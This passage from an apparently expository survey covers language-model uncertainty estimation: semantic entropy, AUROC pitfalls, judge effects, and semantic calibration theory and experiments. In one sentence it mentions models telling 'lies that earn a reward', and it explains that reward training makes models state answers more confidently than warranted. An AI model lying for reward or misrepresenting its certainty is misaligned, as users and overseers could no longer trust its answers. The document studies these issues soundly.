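| RAGTruth | Any claim that the supplied text doesn't support | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

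Semantic entropy was worse than chance on RAGTruth. Its AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.32, so reversing the score would have given 0.68. This may be partly because RAGTruth responses average about 194 tokens and the program compared them whole, whereas OATML had split long texts into claims. Ten summaries of one article will rarely entail each other, even if all of them are faithful to it. RAGTruth also counts a true fact as a hallucination if the article doesn't mention it, so a model's summaries can consistently include the same true fact and still be marked as errors.

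On PreciseWikiQA, the task most like OATML's, semantic entropy did fairly well, but the models got between 86% and 93% of the scored questions wrong. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a warning signal look more useful than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the scores again follow bell curves, now with an AUROC of 0.68. An entropy cut-off low enough to reject 80% of the wrong answers would let through 180 wrong answers and about 43 right ones, so about four in five of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

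The ranking of the 46 measures on one task was also a poor predictor of their ranking on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement between tasks for a given model was only 0.09 to 0.13, while the agreement between models on the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. A measure's success on trivia is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on summaries.

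### Is it just measuring difficulty?

A score could predict errors merely because hard questions produce both more varied answers and more mistakes. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) propose a control for this, which is to check whether the score does better than one based on the question's difficulty alone. They applied it to a discrete form of semantic entropy that compares only the final answers, which they tried as a signal for when a program should pass a question from a small, cheap model to a larger one.

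Their first test used made-up arithmetic problems. Entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, which they initially accepted as a success. But multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which doesn't require running a model, gave 0.839 and 0.830. The differences were within the normal variation between runs, so sampling ten answers per question predicted mistakes no better than this simple calculation.

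The result was different on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems that Wang and colleagues used for self-consistency. For a small version of Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 on 250 problems. Pishehvar and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the lines of calculation in the reference solution. This count had an AUROC of only 0.649, even though it relied on a solution that the model never saw. A separate sample of 150 problems gave similar figures, 0.863 for entropy and 0.621 for difficulty. Here the spread of answers distinguished between problems that needed the same number of steps.

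The entropy of the small model's answers predicted the mistakes of the larger, 12-billion-parameter model much less well than the small model's own. Its AUROC for the larger model was 0.639, almost the same as the 0.633 for difficulty. This suggests that the extra information on GSM8K was about the particular model that produced the samples, and not just the problem.

The small model alone got 37.2% of the problems right and the large one 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, because the program kept the small model's answers to some problems that only it had solved. However, if a large-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small-model one, this was more expensive than always using the large model, because it took ten small-model samples for every problem. Five samples predicted errors about as well as ten (0.865 and 0.862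 in a separate run), while three gave 0.791.

### Unfamiliar names and wrong answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a measure taken inside the network before it produces any text. The study used four models from the Bielik family of Polish language models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions were about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

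The internal measure, activation dispersion, describes how evenly activity is spread over the network's neurons at a given layer. It separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model and the group. These scores are partly due to choosing the best layer after the fact, which could produce about 0.70 to 0.74 even with randomly shuffled labels. On data not used to choose the layer, the scores were still 0.93 to 0.99. Brzezinka computed semantic entropy only for athletes, using five answers each, and its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83.

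Semantic entropy did better at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Dispersion was no better than the entropy of the answer's first token. These figures are rough because there were only 42 famous athletes, but they suggest that the network's activity can show whether a name is familiar without showing whether the model will get the facts right. The smallest model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but gave a fully correct answer for none of the 42 athletes under the stricter of two marking schemes.

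The models almost never used this information to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged. This may help explain why semantic entropy did worse at detecting invented names. If a model answers "footballer" for every unfamiliar athlete, its answers about an invented one may agree with one another and all be false.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

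Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true, so it can't reveal an error that a model repeats every time. If a model has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may give that answer in ten samples out of ten, and a hundred more samples wouldn't expose the error.

OATML claims to detect only what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. OATML distinguishes confabulations from falsehoods that a model learned from its training data, systematic errors of reasoning, and lies that earn a reward. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous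 failures occur when a system does something bad but is confident and systematic.

How common are such mistakes? An AUROC can't tell us by itself. Suppose that a share $c$ of a model's errors are so consistent that their entropy looks just like that of right answers, and that the score identifies the other errors with an AUROC of $A$. The overall AUROC is then

$$0.5c + A(1-c).$$

An overall score of 0.79 could mean that 42% of errors are invisible in this way and the rest are detected perfectly, or that no errors are invisible but detection is imperfect for all of them.

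OATML argues that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, which could in theory detect other kinds too. But the classifier had only 400 training questions from each dataset, and it may have done worse for this or other reasons. The proportion of errors that are confabulations could also change as models change. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a base model, a model that gives an answer 60% of the time could come to give it nearly always. If that answer is false, semantic entropy would fall and the error would be harder to detect.

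Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that token probabilities might catch some repeated mistakes, since a model could reach the same wrong answer every time while giving low probabilities to the words it used. This can happen with long solutions whose wording varies, but it hardly ever happens with a one-word answer sampled at temperature 1, because a model that keeps producing the word must give it a high probability. On GSM8K, token probabilities predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.647, well below the 0.871 for entropy.

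### When several answers are right

The opposite failure occurs when a model gives many different answers that are all good. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is a date?" One answer may describe a fruit, another a day in the calendar and a third a romantic meeting. A model that divides its answers evenly among the three has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake, whereas a model that repeats one nonsensical definition has an entropy of 0.

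They propose to measure the probability that a model gives an adequate answer, which they call ProbAR. A judge, either a person or another model, marks each of $N$ sampled answers $y_n$ as adequate or not, and the score is the share that pass:

$$\text{ProbAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(y_n \text{ is adequate})$$

The judge accepts an answer if it fits any plausible reading of the question. The first model in the example gets a ProbAR of 1, and the second gets 0.

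Ilia and Aziz tested this on four sizes of OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, with ten samples per question. They used 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions from Abg-COQA, where each question is about a short passage, and 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which models must answer from memory. The third task was to guess the next word of a text, where many continuations are acceptable. They replaced some of these texts with unrelated ones of the same length to create cases where the models would fail.

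ProbAR predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison, including those with unambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz attribute its advantage on those questions to confident errors, which a judge can mark as inadequate even if all ten answers agree. The main exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. On that dataset, the models mostly varied their wording and seldom gave answers with different meanings. An ambiguous question raises semantic entropy only if the model responds to more than one reading of it.

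Ilia and Aziz had people group the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by meaning, judge their adequacy and mark the models' main answers. Semantic entropy with these human-made classes still did worse than ProbAR, even when a language model did the judging for ProbAR. Errors in grouping the answers therefore can't explain the result.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair to semantic entropy. ProbAR uses a second model's rating of whether the answers are good, which is close to what the test checks, while semantic entropy uses only the agreement among the answers. Ilia and Aziz also divided each entropy by the largest value possible for the number of classes found. This gives a five–five split between two answers the same score as ten answers that all differ, although the second case contains much more disagreement. Their basic point doesn't depend on the size of ProbAR's advantage, because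 the date example shows that, of variety and error, one can occur without the other.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

The *Nature* study did not separate the two causes of spread. Ilia and Aziz list several proposed ways to do so. Gao and colleagues (2024) vary the prompt, Hou and colleagues (2023) add clarifications to the question, and Yadkori and colleagues (2024) use iterative sampling to compute a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

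Clarifying a question can help show whether the spread of answers comes from ambiguity or from the model's ignorance. For example, "Who was President Bush's vice-president?" has two right answers, Dan Quayle for the elder Bush and Dick Cheney for the younger. Suppose a model gives each name half the time, for an entropy of 0.69 nats, and we then ask about each Bush separately. If the model always answers Quayle for the elder and Cheney for the younger, the entropy for each question is 0, and all the original spread came from ambiguity. If it still gives each name half the time, the entropy stays at 0.69 nats, which suggests that the model can't tell who served with whom.

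In mixed cases, we can use the chain rule for entropy. If $A$ is the answer and $R$ is the reading of the question, then

$$H(A) = I(A;R) + H(A \mid R).$$

The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the part of the entropy that disappears once we fix the reading, and $H(A \mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains. The split depends on which readings we include and how we weight them. If the list leaves out a legitimate reading, we may mistake ambiguity for ignorance. Adding a clarification also changes the prompt, so the pooled answers to the clarified versions may have different proportions from the model's answers to the original question.

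### Judges and answer length

Every AUROC for errors also depends on how the researchers decide what counts as an error. A simple method is to count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. OATML did this for very short answers and counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score, called F1, was above 0.5. But if the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only one word in five matches (the metric ignores "the"), so the F1 is 0.33 and the correct answer is marked wrong. Any uncertainty score that rises with length would then seem to predict errors. For full sentences, OATML switched to GPT-4 and checked its judgments against human ones.

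Even random mistakes by the judge affect the results. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share of answers marked right that are actually wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, the measured AUROC is

$$0.5 + (a-b)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82, while one of 0.60 falls only to 0.58. The AUROC falls more for better measures, so the differences between methods look smaller than they are. Ilia and Aziz saw this pattern when they replaced human verdicts with those of GPT-3.5. Grading mistakes that depend on the score, such as a tendency to mark long answers wrong, can instead raise the measured AUROC.

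The standard a judge applies can matter as much as its accuracy. In Brzezinka's study, a strict judge rated the largest model fully correct about 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A judge that checked only the key facts, and tolerated harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, put the figure at 33. The answers and their entropies were the same, but 14 athletes moved from incorrect to correct in the AUROC calculation.

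On the LongWiki task, the scoring favours long answers. Agnimo and colleagues score each answer by combining the share of its claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. An answer that makes ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48, just below the pass mark of 0.5. A second model used as the judge flagged fewer claims, but it ranked the answers in much the same order, so the comparison between uncertainty measures barely changed.

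Longer responses can also be more likely to contain errors, since they have more room for mistakes. On RAGTruth, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone predicted its hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty measures. Among responses of similar length, however, token count barely predicted hallucinations, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Comparing responses of similar length therefore shows whether a measure adds anything beyond length. For Mistral 7B, the probability of the response still predicted errors within every length group, but for the two Llama models its performance fell to around chance or below.

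### Predicting errors and measuring beliefs

Some researchers take results like these as evidence about what a model knows or believes. OATML writes that the success of semantic entropy suggests models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues argued. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

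A high AUROC doesn't establish that semantic entropy measures a model's credence, because a score can achieve one just by rising when errors become more likely. On the made-up arithmetic problems, counting digits and operations predicted a model's mistakes as well as semantic entropy did, but that count doesn't measure the model's beliefs. On GSM8K, the entropy did carry information about the particular model, but that information could concern how often the model makes mistakes in its working, which reflects its reliability and not necessarily its degree of belief in the answer.

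A low AUROC doesn't count against the belief interpretation either. People hold some false beliefs very confidently, so an accurate measurement of their credences would also fail to flag those errors. If a model really believed that the Great Wall was visible from the Moon, we should expect a good measure of its credence to produce ten identical answers and an entropy of 0.

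## When does an answer's frequency match its chance of being right?

A score can have a high AUROC even if its values make no sense as probabilities. A stricter test is whether the answers a model gives 70% of the time are right 70% of the time. If they are, a user can read an answer's frequency as its chance of being right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) finds that base models usually pass this test when they answer directly, although nobody trained them to. The paper also proposes an explanation and proves part of it.

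### What semantic calibration requires

Nakkiran and colleagues write the clustering rule as a collapsing function, $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a complete response $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. They write the answer distribution as $\pi_x$, where $\pi_x(k)$ is the total probability of the responses in class $k$.

Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest probability. The program also applies $B$ to the reference answer $y$, and the model counts as right if the resulting class, $B_x(y)$, is $k^*$. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence $v$,

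$$P\big(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = v\big) = v.$$

The probability on the left is a share of questions. The top class should be right on 70% of the questions where it has a probability of 0.7.

Whether a model meets this condition depends on $B$. If $B$ groups answers by city, the condition concerns how often the city the model gives most often is correct. If $B$ treats "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different classes, the condition also concerns how often the reference answers use the model's most frequent wording. So a model could easily be calibrated for cities but badly calibrated for wordings.

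The condition also covers only the top class. If a model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, semantic calibration constrains only the 0.6. Full calibration, a stronger property, would require the second answer to be right 30% of the time among all questions with a 0.6–0.3–0.1 split. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is too much to expect, and with many classes nobody could collect enough questions to check it. Their results therefore don't show whether the frequencies of a model's less common answers match their chances of being right.

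### An easy way to lower the loss

Suppose a base model gives its top class a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions, but the top class is right on only 600 of them. The model could do better without learning any new facts. On each question, we multiply the probability of every response in the top class by 0.643 and leave the other probabilities unchanged. The top class's total falls from 0.7 to 0.45, and the total for the rest stays at 0.3. Rescaling the two totals to add up to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

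This change reduces the training penalty, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference text. The part of the loss that depends on the top class was

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

per question, and it falls to

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.673 \text{ nats}.$$

The rest of the loss stays the same because the change preserves the relative probabilities of responses within the top class and of those outside it. The model saves 0.023 nats per question by reducing the top class's probability to 0.6 whenever it would be 0.7. This rule requires no information about which 400 answers are wrong.

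Nakkiran and colleagues consider every rule of this kind. Each rule assigns a number $\tau(v)$ between −1 and 1 to each confidence level $v$, multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by $e^{\tau(v)}$, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is −0.44. They prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to $B$ if and only if no such rule would lower its average loss.

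We can see why from the slope of the loss. Let $a(v)$ be the share of questions at confidence $v$ on which the top class is right. If we start with no reweighting and slightly increase $\tau(v)$, the average loss on those questions changes at a rate of

$$v - a(v).$$

In the example the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so giving the top class less weight reduces the loss. If the model is calibrated, the slope is zero at every level of confidence and no small change helps. Large changes don't help either, because the loss is convex (it curves upwards), so it is lowest where the slope is zero.

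Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if reweighting could barely reduce its loss. However, small calibration errors add much less to the loss than large ones. If the true accuracy is 60%, a confidence of 70% adds 0.023 nats per question, 65% adds 0.005 and 61% adds 0.0002. Training therefore creates little pressure to correct an error of one or two percentage points.

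Theorem 7 holds for any model, any collapsing function and any set of questions, so it can't show by itself that real models are calibrated. We also need a reason to think that training removes these opportunities to lower the loss.

### Reweighting one token at a time

The rule in the example changes the probabilities of complete responses, but a language model produces only next-token probabilities. To make "Canberra" less likely as the final answer, the network has to adjust the probabilities for the first token of the response, before the wording of the answer is determined.

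Nakkiran and colleagues work out the necessary adjustment. For each possible next token $t$, let $g(t)$ be the probability that the response will end up in the top class if it continues with $t$. The new probability of the token is proportional to

$$p(t)\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g(t)\big].$$

Suppose a model's response to the question about Australia's capital can start with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "The", as in "The capital is". If it starts with "The", it goes on to name Canberra 70% of the time. The table shows how the model would reduce Canberra's overall probability from 0.7 to 0.6.

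| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

After "The capital is", the same formula lowers Canberra's probability from 0.7 to 0.6. Canberra's new total is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

The main difficulty is computing the middle column. Before it writes the answer, the network needs to estimate how likely it is to end up with Canberra. Theorem 10 shows that if a model has these estimates, a small additional circuit can compute the new token probabilities from them. The estimates concern only the model's own responses, so the network doesn't need to have the right answer. It may well be able to make them from the question alone when asked for a country's capital, but for a long maths problem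 it would have to predict the result of a calculation it hasn't started.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

According to the full argument, base models are semantically calibrated when they can predict their own answer distributions. Some parts of this argument are better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| A model is calibrated if and only if reweighting its top classes can't lower its loss | Proof (Theorem 7) |
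| Base models have almost no easily learned improvements left | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| A model that can predict its own answer distribution can easily learn the reweighting | Conjecture, with a proof that a small circuit is enough (Theorem 10) |
| Such a base model will be calibrated | Experiments |

In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues proposed the assumption in the second row. A year later they proved, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of improvements, none of those improvements would make the best network in a somewhat larger family any better. But developers don't find the best possible network, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens in practice. Theorem 10 has a similar gap, because training might not find a small circuit even if one exists.

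Nakkiran and colleagues support the assumption by comparing language models with image classifiers, which are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held out of training, and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of mistakes, so they often continue training even as the loss on held-out images rises. If calibration comes from low loss on new examples, we would expect language models to be more reliably calibrated.

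The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Answer frequencies can match the chance of being right only where the training text is a good guide to the right answer. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth, for example, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

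### The 650 evaluations

To test their predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mainly competition-level problems.

Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. They used a script to extract the answers to maths problems and, in most other cases, another language model, Qwen3-14B, to shorten and group the answers.

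They measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ordinary version sorts questions into bins by confidence. If $n_b$ of $N$ questions fall in bin $b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

For example, if a model is 90% confident and 80% accurate on 60 questions, and 50% confident and 50% accurate on another 40, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

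Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. A model's accuracy was unrelated to its calibration error. A weak model can be calibrated if it gives widely varied answers to the questions it tends to get wrong. Complete sentences vary more in wording than short phrases, but this made little difference to calibration, as the theory predicts if the model can anticipate its own answer.

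### Why preference training makes models overconfident

Many of the instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good responses using the same kind of loss as in the original training, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the response that people preferred in a pair. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

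This fits the theory, because Theorem 7 depends on the usual training loss. A calculation also shows why rewards can produce overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question, and on questions like this one the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours giving the first answer 100% of the time, even though that answer is right only 60% of the time.

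Someone who is 60% sure of one of two answers in a quiz gives that answer every time, because giving the other in 40% of attempts would lower their expected score. Similarly, a model trained with rewards may repeat an answer because doing so earns more reward, so a high answer frequency needn't mean that the model has become more certain.

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, but their ICLR 2026 abstract refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that instruction tuning raises accuracy by 3.7% on average but expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Formatting the prompt as a chat, which doesn't change the weights, adds another 2.7% to the ECE.

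### Why chains of thought make base models underconfident

The same base models that were calibrated when they answered maths problems directly became underconfident when they wrote out their working first.

This happens because the test defines confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right. Suppose that on every problem in a set, 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the others make various mistakes that lead to many different wrong answers. With 50 chains, the right answer will almost always be the most common, so the model's confidence will be about 60% and its accuracy close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest lead.

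The 60% instead accurately estimates the chance that a single chain will reach the right answer. An answer's frequency can therefore accurately estimate the reliability of one response but be far too low as an estimate of the chance that the most common answer is correct. Self-consistency improves accuracy because of this difference.

The model could in principle lower its loss by favouring chains that lead to its most common answer. But it would have to estimate, from the first token onwards, which answer each possible chain was likely to reach, and the chain's purpose is usually to work that out. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that chain of thought undermines calibration for the same reason it is useful. Consistent with this, the models were worse calibrated in settings where a small trained add-on predicted their answer distributions poorly from the question alone.

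Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Underconfidence depends on the wrong chains reaching different answers. If most of them make the same mistake, a wrong answer can be the most frequent one by a large margin.

### Do reasoning models repeat their mistakes?

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that can either write a long chain of reasoning or answer without one, with the same weights. Althoubi sampled eight responses per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

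$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, $C$ is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. The table shows averages for the version with 32 billion parameters.

| Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (maths, any answer) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
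| AIME (competition maths) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning increased the figure in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems and both model sizes, with a median rise of 0.13. Models make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the averages with and without reasoning come from different problems, and the problems models still get wrong with reasoning might be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two mistakes in both modes. Reasoning still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median rise of 0.12.

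This makes a high frequency less trustworthy on the problems that a model gets wrong. But with reasoning on, the average share of these problems, where less than half of the responses were right, fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi didn't measure calibration in this comparison, and the two effects would change it in opposite directions, so we can't infer whether reasoning improved or worsened it overall.

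Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its responses agreed. This figure is only a rough guide, because the data came from runs that students submitted for a course, without a record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement also came from the model's tendency to choose options in certain positions, since shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

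### Conflicting results from 2026

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and maths questions. Answer frequency was well calibrated for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even on questions whose responses averaged thousands of tokens. Verbalised confidence and P(True) clustered near certainty and mostly had no useful relation to accuracy.

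The conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues comes partly from a difference in method. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues presented each of the four options to the model separately instead of asking it to choose one. For each option, they sampled ten chains of thought about whether it was correct and measured how far the ten verdicts agreed. This reduces a distribution over many possible answers to a choice between yes and no. They also excluded base models from this experiment because those models did the task badly, so they didn't test the main case in which Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence.

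One of Müller and colleagues' summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also a weak test of calibration because it equals 1 whenever accuracy rises in a straight line with confidence. A model that was right 80% of the time at a frequency of 0.6 and 90% of the time at 0.8 could get a perfect score despite being underconfident. However, they also examined the calibration curves, which they describe as well aligned.

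The number of samples also matters, because small samples overstate the frequency of the top answer. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the more common one has an average frequency of 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50. A study with ten samples may miss some underconfidence that a larger sample would detect.

But these differences may not fully explain the disagreement. Müller and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models with an ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found underconfidence. Müller and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy because they describe the earlier work as limited to short answers, although it included chains of thought on maths.

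Other studies found larger errors. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 responses to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, and scored each response by the share of responses that agreed with it. The typical gap between this share and accuracy was about 25 percentage points, on a measure that gives large gaps extra weight. Some of the error may come from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which usually makes answers more consistent.

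*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examines agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the agreement between repeated runs was 0.09 for Llama, 0.15 for Claude and GPT-5, and 0.17 for Gemini.

Chain of thought may also improve accuracy more than it improves agreement as a sign of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), it raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini by about seven percentage points on both GPQA and AIME. The correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right rose by 0.12 on GPQA, with borderline statistical significance, and by a negligible 0.03 on AIME. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, also found that chain of thought improved calibration little or not at all. Sampling was still better calibrated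 than verbalised confidence in that study.

The evidence for calibration is therefore strongest for base models that answer directly. For the reasoning models that most people now use, the results depend on the task, the decoding settings and how researchers compute the frequencies.

### A constant score can be perfectly calibrated

Calibration is measured over a set of questions, so a score can be calibrated without being informative about any particular question. Matta and colleagues point out that assigning the same score to every question, equal to the model's average accuracy, gives a calibration error of zero.

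Theorem 7 doesn't exclude this case. Its reweighting rules depend only on the top class's probability, so they treat all questions with the same top probability alike. If a model gave its top answer a probability of 0.6 on every question and was right on 60% of them, none of these rules would lower its loss. Actual answer frequencies do vary between questions. We know this from the AUROC in OATML's tests rather than from the calibration, because semantic entropy could not have predicted errors so well if the frequencies were all the same.

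Models can come close to the constant score in practice. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asks models whether one variable directly causes another and how confident they are. For a small Gemma model, adding a chain of thought reduced the ECE of its stated confidence on three networks of variables, but didn't consistently improve the AUROC. The confidence moved closer to the model's average accuracy but didn't become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues warn about the same problem and recommend looking at the whole distribution of scores alongside the ECE.

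A model can also be calibrated on a set of questions overall but miscalibrated on each topic within it. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on each of 200 questions, 100 about capitals and 100 about mountains. If that answer is right for 90 of the capital questions and 50 of the mountain questions, the model's overall accuracy is 70%, so it is calibrated overall. But it is 20 points underconfident about capitals and 20 points overconfident about mountains.

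Matta and colleagues make this point with a more extreme subset, the questions the model gets wrong. Accuracy there is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high. This is true but proves less than the example of capitals and mountains, where anyone can tell the two kinds of question apart in advance. Nobody can pick out the questions the model will get wrong that way, and even an ideal weather forecaster would look overconfident if we counted only the days her forecasts failed.

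Nakkiran and colleagues partly answer this for groups that a model can recognise, by describing an extension of Theorem 7 in which the reweighting rules may also depend on a question's group. The model in the example could then lower its loss by raising the probability of its top answers to 0.9 on capitals and lowering it to 0.5 on mountains. If base models already make every easy improvement to their loss, they should be calibrated on each group that they can easily identify. Consistent with this, base models that answered directly were calibrated on separate sets of trivia and maths questions, but the experiments don't show that these models are calibrated on narrower topics within each set.

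Whether an answer's frequency counts as calibrated depends on which set of questions we group its question with. A question about the capital of Australia belongs to the set of questions about capitals, but also to the sets of questions about Australia and of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Among questions where the model's top answer has a frequency of 0.7, the model could be right 90% of the time in one of these sets and 40% of the time in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

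## Do answer frequencies behave like coherent degrees of belief?

Calibration compares a model's answer frequencies with the truth, but we can also check whether the frequencies are consistent with one another. Someone who is 60% confident that David Fincher comes from Denver should be at least 60% confident that he comes from the United States, wherever he actually comes from. If answer frequencies are rational degrees of belief, they should follow such rules too.

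### Sampling faithfulness

Matta and colleagues spell out the assumption that would turn frequencies into credences. They start with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. A question $x$ has one correct answer in each world, which they write as $A_x$. In some worlds the director of *Fight Club* is Fincher, and in others it is Sofia Coppola. A coherent believer divides a total probability of 1 among the worlds, and her credence in an answer $y$ is the total probability of the worlds where $y$ is correct:

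$$c(x, y) = P(A_x = y)$$

The answer distribution involves a different kind of chance. If $Z_x$ is the semantic class of a response that a program samples from the model, then the probability of class $y$ is

$$g(x, y) = P_{\text{gen}}(Z_x = y).$$

The randomness in $A_x$ represents ignorance about a fixed fact, while the randomness in $Z_x$ comes from drawing tokens. Nothing in the definitions makes the two probabilities equal. The earlier quiz contestant, who is 60% sure of an answer but gives it every time, has a $c$ of 0.6 and a $g$ of 1. Sampling faithfulness is the assumption that, at the temperature used for sampling, a language model is different from this contestant:

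$$g(x, y) = c(x, y) \quad \text{for every question and answer.}$$

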